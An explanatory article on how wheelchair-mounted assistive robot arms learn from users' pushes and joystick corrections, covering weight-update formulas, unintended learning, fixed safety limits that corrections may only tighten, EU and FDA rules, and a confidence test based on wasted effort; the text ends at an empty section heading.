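# When an assistive robot arm should refuse to learn from a correction

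## How a robot arm learns from a correction, and how that goes wrong

An assistive robot arm is a motorised arm, usually attached to a powered wheelchair, that reaches, grasps and carries for a person who has lost much of the use of their own arms. *Control of a Wheelchair-Mounted 6DOF Assistive Robot With Chin and Finger Joysticks* lists stroke, spinal cord injury, accidents and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that progressively takes away muscle control) among the causes of this loss. Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, count three models that have reached the market: the Exxomove Bateo, the iARM and Kinova's JACO.

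Serving drinks is one of the most common jobs for an assistive robot arm. In *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 85 people with ALS for whom German clinics had started to procure a JACO arm, 72 of whom had severe loss of arm function. Of the 14 who later reported on living with the arm, 11 used it to serve drinks and 10 used it every day.

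Research versions of these arms can plan a motion themselves and then change it when a person objects. A correction is any input a person uses to change what the robot is doing, such as a push on the arm, a joystick command or a spoken instruction. An arm that learns from corrections saves its user from repeating them, but it can also pick up habits that nobody meant to teach it. It therefore needs a rule, called the gate, for deciding whether a correction may change its lasting behaviour.

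### How people correct an arm

The most direct way to correct a robot arm is to push it, and much of the research on learning from corrections studies pushes. Users vary greatly in how well they can push. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested a Kinova arm with 12 people. On a standard self-care questionnaire, two of them scored in the "no problem" range and three in the "severe" range. If a user has little arm function, any push is likely to come from a caregiver, and the user has to correct the arm some other way.

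These channels limit what a user can convey to the arm. A two-axis joystick cannot steer every joint at once, so Styler and colleagues' participants pressed a button to cycle through four modes: horizontal movement, vertical movement with wrist rotation, wrist orientation, and the gripper. Nanavati, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots*, describe a project in which most participants could control only one or two directions of movement and the researchers built a head-motion interface for an arm with seven. They also report that a user's vocal strength can vary from day to day, which affects how accurately speech systems work.

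The channels are also noisy. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, distinguish the action a person intends from the action the device measures, and argue that motor impairment makes a mismatch more likely. Their hardest case is sip-and-puff, in which the user breathes in or out through a straw. The same breaths move the robot and switch its mode, and fatigue, stress or saliva in the straw can turn one command into another. Making an interface reliable can also mean giving the user fewer commands. In a twelve-day home study reported in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), a man steered a robot with muscle signals from both hands, and the researchers cut his right-hand gestures from five to three because the software could not classify the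 others consistently.

The formulas below describe a push. They also apply to a joystick command once software converts it into a displacement of the arm's path. A spoken instruction needs an extra step to translate the words into a change in the motion.

### From a push to a new set of weights

A feature is a measurable property of a motion, such as the cup's height above the table. The planner evaluates each feature at every point along a path (a waypoint) and adds up the results. The list of totals is written Φ. Each feature has a weight, and the list of weights is θ. The cost of a path is

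θᵀΦ = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + …

and the planner chooses the path with the lowest cost. A positive weight on height makes high paths expensive, and a negative one makes them cheap. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, for example, gave a JACO three features: the squared speed of the motion, the distance from the table, and closeness to a laptop. All the preferences a robot can express by weighting its features make up its feature space.

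A push happens at one moment, whereas the cost belongs to a whole path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, bridge the two by bending the planned path in the direction of the push:

corrected path = planned path + μA⁻¹U

Here U contains the push at the waypoint where it occurred and zeros everywhere else, μ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix A ties each waypoint to its neighbours. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that these ties make the whole path bend like an elastic band with its two ends fixed, whereas without them only the waypoint the person touched would jump.

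The robot now has two paths to compare, and it treats the corrected one as the path the person would have preferred. It looks for new weights θ′ that make the corrected path as cheap as possible relative to the planned one, with a penalty for moving far from the old weights. In symbols, it minimises

θ′ᵀ(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned) + ‖θ′ − θ‖² / 2α

Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule:

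θ′ = θ − α(Φ_corrected − Φ_planned)

The number α sets how far one correction can move the weights. Bajcsy and colleagues maximise a reward instead of minimising a cost, so their version has a plus sign. The minus sign follows *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018).

With this ungated update, every push that changes a feature total changes the weights. Bobu and colleagues showed in 2018 that a more general rule reduces to this update when the robot assigns zero probability to a correction lying outside its feature space.

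### A push that teaches the wrong lesson

For example, an arm might carry a cup to a seated user who can still push the arm a little. Its one adjustable feature is the cup's height above the table, which has a weight of 0.2. Another term, which corrections do not change, favours short, smooth motion. The arm has no feature for distance from the user's body.

The cup passes too close to the user's chest, and the user pushes it sideways with 8 newtons of force, roughly enough to hold up an 800-gram bag. The user also accidentally pushes it down with 2 newtons.

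Suppose the path has nine waypoints between its fixed ends, the user pushes at the middle one, and the software measures height in decimetres. With μ = 0.12 and the simplest form of A, the downward part of the push lowers the middle waypoint by 6 cm and its neighbours on each side by 4.8, 3.6, 2.4 and 1.2 cm. That adds up to 30 cm, so the summed height falls by 3. The sideways part bends the path four times as far, up to 24 cm at the middle, and leaves no trace in Φ, because no feature measures it. With α = 0.1 the update is

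0.2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5

The penalty on height is now two and a half times what it was, while the term for smooth motion has not changed, so the arm plans a lower path. It keeps the cup close to the table, which the user did not ask for, and still passes just as near the user's chest. The user will probably push again. If the second push dips as the first one did, the weight on height rises to 0.8.

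When a correction changes the weights in this way, the result is called unintended learning, a lasting change in behaviour that the person did not mean to cause. Bobu and colleagues' 2018 paper opens with an illustration of this failure, in which a woman pushes the arm away from herself and the robot learns to move closer to the table.

The example has two separate faults, and fixing one leaves the other. If the designer had included a feature for distance from the body, the sideways bend would add 12 to the summed distance and move that feature's weight from 0 to −1.2. The robot would then favor paths farther from the body, as the user wanted. But the height weight would still rise to 0.5, because the push also lowered the arm.

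To keep a robot from learning from the accidental part of a push, Losey and colleagues tried updating only the feature that changed most. With both features present, this rule updates distance (12 against 3) and leaves height alone. It fails in the original example because height is the only adjustable feature and therefore the one that changed most. They compared the rule with the ordinary update in a study of 12 people who corrected a JACO carrying a cup. Updating one feature at a time produced fewer weight changes in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what the robot had learned. But when the cup's height was the only thing wrong, the one-feature rule left a larger error in height than the ordinary update did.

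Unintended learning also happens when people try to correct only one thing. In a 2018 study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a JACO arm once as it carried a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from the person or the cup's tilt. The team then recalculated what the robot would have registered with only some of those features. When the feature being corrected was missing, the totals of the remaining features still shifted noticeably, and the ungated update would have turned those shifts into new weights. In a 2020 example from the same group, a person tries to keep a mug upright, but the robot's only feature is distance from the table. The weight on that distance wanders, and the arm's path starts to oscillate.

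### Obeying a correction without learning from it

A robot can obey a push, which means giving way while the person pushes, and it can learn from the push, which means changing the weights that will shape its later motion. Different parts of the software do these two jobs. Impedance control usually handles the first by making the arm behave like a spring and damper centred on the planned path, so that it yields to a hand and returns when the hand lets go. The update rule handles the learning. Switching off the update leaves the yielding intact, so a robot can obey a push and still refuse to learn from it. Shared control, in which the person and the robot steer together, already works this way. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that it lets a user correct a motion temporarily without altering long-term behaviour.

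Bajcsy and colleagues compared a JACO arm that learned from people's pushes with one that only obeyed them, using tasks in which the arm carried a cup. Ten participants each tried both. When the robot learned, people used less force and spent less time pushing. On a seven-point scale where higher meant less effort, they rated the learning robot 5.10 and the other 1.25. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable. However, the robot had the relevant feature in every task and all ten participants had technical backgrounds, so the result supports learning when the robot has the right features and the pushes are fairly good.

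Bajcsy and colleagues' update changes the rest of the current motion, which lasted 15 seconds in their experiment. They left open when a robot should carry new weights over to the next task. For an assistive arm, that carry-over matters most. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, build their method on the observation that people repeat the tasks that matter to them day after day, so a wrong weight that carried over would affect the task each time it was repeated.

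There is also good reason for the robot to obey a correction it declines to learn from. *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants preferred full joystick control to delegating tasks to the software, even though the joystick took more mental work. A robot that ignored pushes it could not interpret would take away the control these users valued. The exception is a correction that would violate a protected constraint, a safety limit that no correction may loosen.

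### Four outcomes and two errors

The gate can do one of four things with a correction. The table applies each to the height weight in the cup example.

| Outcome | Height weight after the push | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Learn | Rises from 0.2 to 0.5 at once | The robot's features explain what the person meant |
| Refuse | Stays at 0.2, and the robot discards the correction | The features cannot explain the push, or the change would loosen a safety limit |
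| Hold | Stays at 0.2 unless someone confirms the change | The push fits several meanings, or its truth is uncertain |
| Refer to a person | Stays at 0.2 until that person decides | The user and a caregiver want opposite things |

Choosing among them requires estimating how well the robot's features explain the push, a quantity called situational confidence. Any such estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the gate can make two kinds of error. A wrong acceptance is learning from a correction that the robot should have refused, as when the height weight goes to 0.5. A wrong refusal is rejecting a correction that the robot should have learned from. If the user had pushed straight down because they wanted the cup lower, and the gate had refused the push, the cup would come in too high at every later drink.

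Jonnavittula and colleagues describe how a robot arm that works from a fixed list of tasks can wrongly refuse a user's guidance. If the user steers the arm towards a fridge and that task is not on the list, the software treats the attempt as a mistake and guides the arm towards a task that is, even if the user keeps trying.

Someone with strong, steady arms can fix either error with another push, but many users of assistive arms need much more effort. To undo the wrong acceptance in the cup example, a person whose last push went wrong must make a clean upward push that raises the summed height by 3. With a joystick like the one in Styler and colleagues' 2025 study, the user has to change modes between moving the cup away from the body and moving it up. The first five participants in that study became so tired in a single six-hour session that the researchers split the protocol into two shorter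 visits and removed some steps. A wrong refusal also uses up some of the user's limited strength at every repetition.

The user also can't count on someone else to step in. One of Styler and colleagues' participants said caregiver service was hard to get in the evenings and at weekends, and nine of the 12 said they would try a task with the arm before asking a caregiver. If the arm learns a bad habit on a Friday evening, the user may have to wait until Monday for a helper to correct it.

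Holding a correction or referring it to a person can prevent both errors, but someone then has to answer a question. If the user has to answer, they must use the same joystick, straw or tired voice they used to make the correction, so a gate that prompts questions too often becomes another burden.

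## Fixing the safety limits that no correction may loosen

Before the gate evaluates any correction, someone has to decide which parts of the arm's behaviour a correction may change. In the cup example, the candidates for protection are how hard the arm may press on a person, how fast it may move near the face, what it must not hit, and how far each joint may turn. A mistake in one of these can injure the user, whereas a mistake in the cup's usual height means the user has to push the arm again.

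### Dividing limits from preferences

Most of these properties have a part that needs protection and a part that the robot can safely learn.

| Property | Protected constraint | Learnable preference |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | The most force the arm may apply to a person | How lightly the cup rests against the lip |
| Speed near the face | The highest speed within a set distance of the mouth | Any slower speed |
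| Collision | No path through the user, the wheelchair or the table | How much extra room to leave |
| Joint limits | The range through which each joint may turn | The arm's posture within that range |

The manufacturer is best placed to set the protected column, because a safe value depends on the arm's weight, brakes and sensors. A clinician or technician can then choose a value for one person within a range the manufacturer has tested. Corrections can change the arm's behavior only below that value.

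Some experimental evidence supports treating safety as common to all users and preferences as personal. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) studied groups of users who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. In two simulated tasks, they trained a single reward (the reverse of a cost) on data in which the majority supplied ten times as many preferences as the others. The reward still ranked safe motions above unsafe ones, but it overrated whatever the majority liked.

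A designer could try to protect a limit by making it one more feature with a very large weight. Lin and Brown's analysis shows how large the penalty would have to be. Suppose a path has L steps, and the user's other preferences can add or subtract at most R at each step. The best unsafe path can gain LR and the worst safe path can lose LR, so a penalty K for one unsafe step keeps every safe path ahead if

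K > 2LR

For a path with nine waypoints, the penalty K has to exceed 18R, but R can grow as the robot learns. Two dipping pushes raised the weight on the cup's height from 0.2 to 0.8. If height is the feature that sets R, those pushes quadrupled R, and a penalty that was large enough when the arm left the factory may now be too small. A protected constraint therefore has to stay outside the weighted sum, as a condition that every plan must meet.

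### Planning inside fixed limits

Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, built a planner that keeps safety limits separate from preferences and used it on a robot that feeds people. The planner treats each decision as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which it must choose values for a set of variables that together satisfy a list of conditions. For a bite of food, the variables include the position of the plate, the joint angles of the arm and the choice of sauce.

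1. Software written by the engineers looks at what has happened so far and produces the variables and a set of fixed constraints, C. These include conditions that the plate and the drink do not collide and that the arm can physically reach its pose.
2. Further software adds a set of personal constraints, C_p. Each is a yes-or-no test with a parameter that the robot can learn. One test scores how much the arm would block the user's view and rejects any pose that scores above that user's threshold. Another gives a language model a written summary of the user's tastes and asks whether they would enjoy a particular sauce.
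3. A solver searches for values that satisfy C and C_p together, and the robot carries out the resulting plan.
4. The robot updates the parameters of C_p from the user's feedback. For example, it sometimes asks whether the arm is blocking the user's view and stores the answer with the arm's current pose. C stays as the engineers wrote it.
5. When the robot has permission to explore, it stops treating C_p as a requirement. It looks for the plan whose personal tests it is least sure about, so that the user's reaction will teach it the most, but the plan must still satisfy everything in C.
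6. If no plan satisfies both sets, the robot can drop C_p and plan again with C alone. If C has no solution either, it switches to a default fallback behaviour.

Written as a formula, the exploration in step 5 chooses the plan v that maximises

(1/|C_p|) Σ H(C_p(v)), subject to C(v) = True for every C

where the sum runs over the personal constraints and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the robot gives "yes" and "no" equal odds.

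Silver and colleagues tested the replanning in step 6 in a cooking simulation where the robot often had too few ingredients to satisfy the user's tastes. With replanning, the robot served a meal every time and met the user's preferences in 21% of tasks. Without it, the robot served a meal in only 31% of tasks. An assistive arm should likewise give up preferences when it must, but never a safety limit.

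Step 5 affects where a designer should put a borderline case, because the robot may deliberately test anything in C_p. In one simulation, the robot learns how far a user in bed can reach by offering books at positions it is unsure about. That is reasonable if a failed handover only wastes time. If stretching too far would hurt the user's shoulder, the reach limit belongs in C.

### What the feeding experiments measured

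Silver and colleagues ran their main comparison in three simulated environments. The robot cooked meals to a user's taste, dusted the two of seven surfaces that a user wanted cleaned, and fetched books for a user in bed. They compared their method with four alternatives: a robot that never learned, one that ignored the personal constraints while exploring, one that always enforced what it had learned so far, and one that switched at random between ignoring and enforcing the constraints. Over ten runs per environment, their method learned what the user wanted faster and more accurately than all four.

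They then showed 60 people a sequence of five meals on a website and asked them to compare the method's choices with those of a robot that did not personalise. Thirteen of them had experience of being fed as adults. From the second meal on, participants significantly preferred the personalised choices. One participant completed four meals online and a fifth with a real Kinova arm. The robot moved the plate to keep the participant's view clear, and also moved a drink that the researchers had not included in the earlier meals.

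The researchers measured how well the robot satisfied its users' preferences and did not report counts of collisions, excessive force or near misses. All four alternatives in the simulations also had the same fixed constraints, so the comparison could not have shown that one method was safer than another. The design's safety comes from those constraints, C, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on how well engineers write them. If the engineers forget about hot drinks, the arm can satisfy every constraint and still scald someone. Users gave feedback mostly as answers and comments, so the experiments did not test what happens when a push contains an accidental dip.

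### Corrections may tighten a limit but not loosen it

Any plan that satisfies both C and C_p also satisfies C. Adding personal constraints can therefore rule plans out but can never let new ones in. If corrections can change only C_p, they can make a limit stricter for one user but cannot relax it for anyone. For a limit that is a single number, such as top speed near the face, the one-way rule is

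limit in force = min(fixed limit, personal limit)

and corrections move only the personal limit.

A correction may tighten a safety limit but not loosen it, because loosening one by mistake is much more dangerous. An accidental push that tightens the speed limit makes the drink arrive slowly, while one that loosens it brings the cup towards the user's mouth at a speed that nobody has tested. As the cup example showed, a user can easily push in a direction they did not intend.

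The personal limit must be able to rise again, up to the fixed limit. Otherwise accidental tightenings would gradually make the arm useless, and only a technician could undo them. People also change their minds. In another of Silver and colleagues' simulations, the user's tastes shifted every 3,000 steps. A robot that kept all its old data got steadily worse, while one that cleared its memory at each shift recovered quickly.

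The designer also has to work out which direction is safer for each limit. Lower speed near the face is safer, but a lower grip force could make the arm drop the cup, so grip force needs a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Limits can also interact. A larger distance from the chest might move the cup closer to the face, so the robot has to check the whole plan against C whenever it tightens a limit.

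### A request to go faster than the limit

Suppose the fixed limit on the cup's speed within 20 cm of the mouth is 10 cm per second, and the arm starts with a preferred speed of 6 cm per second. The user finds this slow and pushes the cup towards their mouth. Each push raises the preferred speed by 2 cm per second, so two pushes bring it to the limit.

A third push would raise the preferred speed to 12 cm per second, but the robot leaves it at 10 and tells the user, by voice or on a screen, that this is the fastest it may move near the face. The limit also applies during the push, so the arm moves no faster than 10 cm per second while the user is pushing it.

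Without the message, the user could not tell whether the robot had refused the correction or failed to register the push, and might waste effort pushing again. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest that when a robot using their planner cannot satisfy a preference, it can tell the user and offer a plan that leaves the preference out.

A common alternative is to put a filter between the planner and the motors, which reduces any command that exceeds a limit. *Credit Assignment Safety Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Prabhakar and Billard, 2021), for example, describes a filter of this general kind, designed with assistive wheelchairs in mind. A filter would keep the cup at 10 cm per second, but the learned preference would still rise with every push. The table compares a robot that has only a filter with one that also applies the limit to what it learns. All speeds are in centimetres per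 second.

| | Filter only: stored preference | Filter only: actual speed | Limit on learning: preference and actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| After 2 pushes for more speed | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After 6 pushes for more speed | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| After 1 push for less speed | 16 | 10 | 8 |

If the user later wants the cup to slow down, the robot with the limit on learning responds to the first push, while the robot with only a filter does not slow down until the fifth. Control engineers call this problem windup, in which a controller keeps increasing a command that the machine cannot carry out and then has to undo the excess.

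The stored preference can also affect the arm elsewhere. If the software applies it when the cup is far from the face, the cup will cross the table at 18 cm per second. If a technician later raises the limit near the mouth to 15 cm per second, the arm will immediately speed up to that limit.

The robot should therefore apply the limit to the learned value as well as to the motion, and keep the filter as a backup. This is simple when the learned preference is a speed. When the robot learns weights in a cost function, it has to plan with the new weights and check the result before it keeps them. It can also log the four refused requests to show a technician that the user wanted more speed, but the log must not influence the motion.

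### Learning the limits themselves from people

Some researchers let people teach a robot its limits. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* that engineers often cannot write a limit down. For example, a restaurant robot carrying a tray has to balance its speed against the weight of the food and its surroundings. Diners may also differ in whether they are comfortable with the robot a foot or two away.

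Xie and colleagues' robot uses model predictive control (MPC), so it repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. The safety limit is a weighted sum of features that must not exceed zero, and the robot has to find the weights. It starts with a box containing every candidate combination of weights. Each correction rules out part of the box, and the robot takes its next weights from near the centre of what remains. With r unknown weights, every correction removes at least a fraction 1/r of the remaining volume, so they can calculate a maximum number of corrections in advance.

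The method uses the direction of a correction but not its size, which could suit people who cannot control how hard they push. In a pendulum simulation, it needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with about 240 for a method that also used their size. A simulated two-joint arm learned to move through a narrow passage in 25 to 30 simulated corrections. Xie and colleagues also asked 15 people to teach a real Franka arm to pour water from a moving watering pot into a sink. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with an average of about seven corrections per success.

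One assumption behind these numbers is that corrections point, on average, towards safety, which may not hold for users of an assistive arm. A wrong correction can permanently rule out the right weights. Xie and colleagues identify such mistakes as the main reason for failure in their user studies.

The other assumption is that people correct a robot before it becomes unsafe. The robot therefore also takes each correction as evidence that its current plan is still acceptable, and discards any version of the limit that would forbid that plan. Suppose a user needs several seconds to operate a joystick, and the cup is already too close when the correction arrives. The robot could then treat this distance as safe, even though the user was asking for more room.

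A limit learned in this way is also accurate only where people have corrected the robot. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, participants taught a drone to fly through a gate. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone learned where the top edge was but nothing about the bottom edge. The method can detect when no weights in its box fit the corrections, because its estimate then moves to the edge of the box. In the pendulum simulation, this check stopped the learning after seven corrections.

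*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires less of the person, who watches recordings or simulations of the robot and stops any run that looks unsafe. The software stores the robot's state at each stop, and later warns whenever the robot comes within a distance d of one of those states.

To choose d, the software measures how far each stored stop is from its nearest neighbour among the others and sorts these distances from smallest to largest. With N stops and a chosen miss rate ε, it takes the distance at position

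k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives guarantees without assuming a particular data distribution. Here it guarantees that, on average, the system will miss no more than a fraction ε of the cases in which the person would have stopped the robot. Because k cannot exceed N, the number of stops limits how low ε can go. With 25 stops, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or about 4%, and guaranteeing 1% takes 99 stops.

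Feldman and colleagues tested the system only on quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. In one simulation, the drone hit an obstacle in 52% of flights. With ε set to 0.2, there were no collisions in 50 test flights, although the warnings went off often.

The results were worse when the researchers used the learned region as a constraint on the planner. With ε at 0.1, the drone still crashed in 32% of flights, mostly near the corners of obstacles. Avoiding the region had changed where the drone flew, so the original stops no longer represented its mistakes. A version that steered back towards recorded safe flights when it was predicted to enter the region crashed 14% of the time.

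Feldman and colleagues also consider what to do when two people disagree about what is unsafe. The software can keep a separate region for each person and give a warning in either. This follows the one-way rule, since each person can add to what the robot treats as unsafe but cannot remove what the other has added.

Prabhakar and Billard's filter learns from both failed and successful attempts, and users can rank the attempts to set their own level of caution. Their preliminary test simulated a point moving around a single obstacle, with collisions as the failures. For an arm moving a cup near a face, the collisions would also have to be simulated.

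An assistive arm could use any of these methods to set personal limits inside the fixed ones. A warning that misses 4% of unsafe approaches is still useful if a fixed speed limit also applies in those cases. It would not be good enough as the only protection for someone who cannot move their head away.

### When a user wants to accept more risk

A competent adult may understand the risk of having the arm move a cup faster and want it anyway. People who can lift their own cup often make this kind of choice without needing a manufacturer's permission. A fixed limit takes the choice away from someone who already has less control over daily life than most people. The wheelchair users who preferred full joystick control in Styler and colleagues' study would probably object to such a limit.

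A clinician or technician should be able to change the limit through a separate, recorded procedure. The user asks for the change, the professional discusses the risk and tests the new value with them, and the robot stores the old value, the new one, the date and the reason. The conversation can establish that the user understands the risk and has chosen it, which a push cannot do because the robot can't reliably distinguish a decision from a spasm. The user can also point to the log of refused requests as evidence that the limit gets in the way every day.

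This answer justifies preventing corrections from loosening the limit, but it does not fully meet the objection. The professional can still refuse, and getting an appointment may take weeks. A manufacturer can reduce the problem by testing a wide range of values in advance, allowing remote appointments and letting the user return to the stricter value at any time without help. A separate problem is who may order a change when the user and a caregiver disagree. Some limits, such as the range of a joint, should stay fixed whatever anyone prefers, because exceeding them could break the arm.

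### What standards and regulators require

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal service robots, and it includes requirements for physical contact between robots and people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition in 2014, and by June 2026 a final draft of its replacement was awaiting approval. ISO does not intend the new edition to cover medical applications, so it suits an arm sold as a personal-care product better than one sold as a medical device.

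The European Union's new machine safety law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Its design requirements come close to the one-way rule. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the operator nor the machine may change settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

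Under the Regulation, as summarised in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning and that ensure safety functions. A safety function carries out a protective measure, so its failure could increase a risk. A learned speed limit or warning system would probably meet that definition, but software that learns how high a user likes the cup probably would not, provided that separate, fixed limits keep the motion safe. Keeping protected constraints out of the learning software may therefore also make an arm easier to approve.

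The testing company Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. The term could cover only systems that go on learning after sale, or it could also include those that finished their training in the factory. An arm that learns from its user's corrections is self-evolving on either reading, so the important question is whether that learning performs a safety function.

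The EU has also changed how the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that a system intended solely for user assistance or convenience does not fulfil a safety function for the purposes of the AI Act. According to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the 2026 regulation also exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct application and instructs the European Commission to add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so manufacturers designing arms now do not yet know all the rules they will have to meet.

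The Machinery Regulation also affects how a clinician can adjust a limit. A change is a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a hazard, or increases a risk, that calls for new protective measures. An adjustment within a range the manufacturer has planned and tested is not one. Medical devices are not among the products the Regulation excludes, but an arm sold as one must also comply with the EU's medical-device law, which takes priority where it covers the same risk more specifically.

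In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan sets out which changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect safety. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan for the cup arm could allow corrections to change the preferred speed to anything up to the limit of 10 cm per second, but not to change the limit. Because the plan is part of an application to sell the device, a manufacturer can use one only for an arm that needs FDA authorisation before sale.

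## Testing whether the robot's features can explain a correction

Fixed limits keep the robot's motion safe in the cup example, but they do not stop it from learning the wrong lesson. No limit forbids carrying a cup close to the table, so the accidental dip in the user's sideways push can still change the weight on height. The gate must detect when a push is about something the robot has no feature for. Bobu and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2018 and extended it in 2020. The formulas below use the 2020 paper's notation and sign conventions.

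The test measures wasted effort. Someone who wants the cup lower will mostly push it down, because pushing sideways takes effort without changing the height. If a much smaller push would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, the person was probably trying to change something other than those features.

### A model of imperfect pushing

To measure wasted effort, the robot needs a model of how people choose a push. Bobu and colleagues assume that a person weighs the cost of the corrected path against the effort of correcting it:

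total cost = θᵀΦ_corrected + λ‖u‖²

Here u lists the force of the push in each direction, ‖u‖² is the sum of the squares of those forces, and λ measures how much the person minds the effort.

Nobody finds the cheapest push exactly, so the model makes cheap pushes more likely without making them certain:

P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β(θᵀΦ_corrected + λ‖u‖²))

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over every possible push turns it into a probability. Researchers call this a noisily rational model, or a Boltzmann model, after the physicist whose formula it uses.

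β sets how strongly people favor pushes with lower cost. Suppose the cost of one push is one unit lower than that of another. With β = 0, the person is equally likely to make either. With β = 1, the lower-cost push is about 2.7 times as likely, and with β = 5, it is about 148 times as likely.

Earlier methods usually fixed β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate a new value from each correction. If a push looks almost random under whichever weights the robot tries, the estimate is low, probably because the robot lacks the right feature. β can therefore serve as the robot's situational confidence.

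### The smallest push with the same effect

Estimating β and the weights θ together is too slow to do while the arm is moving. Bobu and colleagues therefore separate the two by assuming that the person first decides what the path's feature totals should be and then chooses a push to produce them. Every push that produces the same totals has the same path cost, θᵀΦ_corrected, so this term cancels and the pushes differ only in effort.

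The robot then searches for u*, the smallest push that would have produced the same totals:

minimise ‖u*‖² subject to Φ(planned path + μA⁻¹U*) = Φ_corrected

where U* contains u* at the waypoint the person pushed and zeros elsewhere. The wasted effort is

W = ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²

To get from W to β, the robot needs the probability of the actual push among all the pushes with the same effect. That involves an integral with no simple solution, so Bobu and colleagues use a Laplace approximation, which replaces the integral with the area under a bell curve centred on u*. The result is

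P(u | Φ_corrected, β) ≈ constant × β^(k/2) × exp(−βλW)

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push. The best estimate of β is the value that makes the actual push most probable. The logarithm of the expression is (k/2) ln β − βλW plus a constant, and setting its derivative to zero gives k/(2β) = λW. Therefore

β = k / (2λW) = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

In the cup example, the user can push sideways or down, so k = 2, and λ can be 1. Height is the only adjustable feature, and only the downward force changes it, so u* is always the downward part of the push. The table shows five pushes, in newtons, that all lower the path by the same amount.

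| Push (sideways, down) | Wasted effort W | β |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 0 | No upper limit |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 0.25 |
| (4, 2) | 16 | 0.063 |
| (8, 2) | 64 | 0.016 |

The ungated update would be the same for all five pushes because they change the summed height by the same amount. The user's actual push, in the last row, has the lowest situational confidence.

The push in the first row wastes nothing, so the formula divides by zero. Bobu and colleagues note that it is often appropriate to use a prior on β, an assumption about which values are plausible before the push. With a prior proportional to exp(−cβ), for example, the estimate becomes k/(2(λW + c)) and cannot exceed k/(2c).

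The estimate depends on the force of a push as well as its direction. A push of (4, 1) has the same direction as (8, 2) and half the force, but it wastes a quarter as much effort, so its β is four times as high. The same value of β can therefore mean different things for a strong caregiver and a weak user.

On a real arm, u is a set of joint torques and the features are rarely as simple as height, so software has to search for u* numerically. Bobu and colleagues used a standard optimiser and found that it could fail from a bad starting guess. It gave reasonable answers when it started from a push that did not meet the constraint, such as no push at all.

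### From β to a probability

A β of 0.016 is low compared with 0.25, but this comparison isn't enough for the robot to decide whether to learn. Bobu and colleagues introduce a variable E, which is 1 if some weighting of the robot's features explains the correction and 0 if none does. The robot needs P(E = 1 | β), the probability that its features explain a push with this β.

It gets this probability from corrections whose explanation is already known. In their 2018 study of single pushes, Bobu and colleagues knew what each participant was trying to correct, so they could label every push as explained or unexplained for any set of features. The same push could be an example of either kind, depending on the set. They calculated β for every example and fitted separate chi-squared distributions, which cover only positive values and have a long right tail, to the explained and unexplained pushes.

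The two curves are P(β | E = 1) and P(β | E = 0). If the robot starts by treating E = 1 and E = 0 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(E = 1 | β) = P(β | E = 1) / (P(β | E = 1) + P(β | E = 0))

For the cup example, suppose the probability is 0.05 when β is 0.016 and 0.8 when β is 0.25. These two values do not come from an experiment. A probability of 0.05 would mean that, when β is 0.016, the curve for unexplained pushes is 19 times as high as the curve for explained ones.

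The equal starting odds are also a choice, and odds that favour E = 1 make the gate more likely to accept a correction that the robot's features can't explain. A designer who believes that nine corrections in ten concern a known feature would multiply the odds in favour of E = 1 by nine, which would raise the probability for the first push from 0.05 to 9/28, or about 0.32.

### Scaling the update

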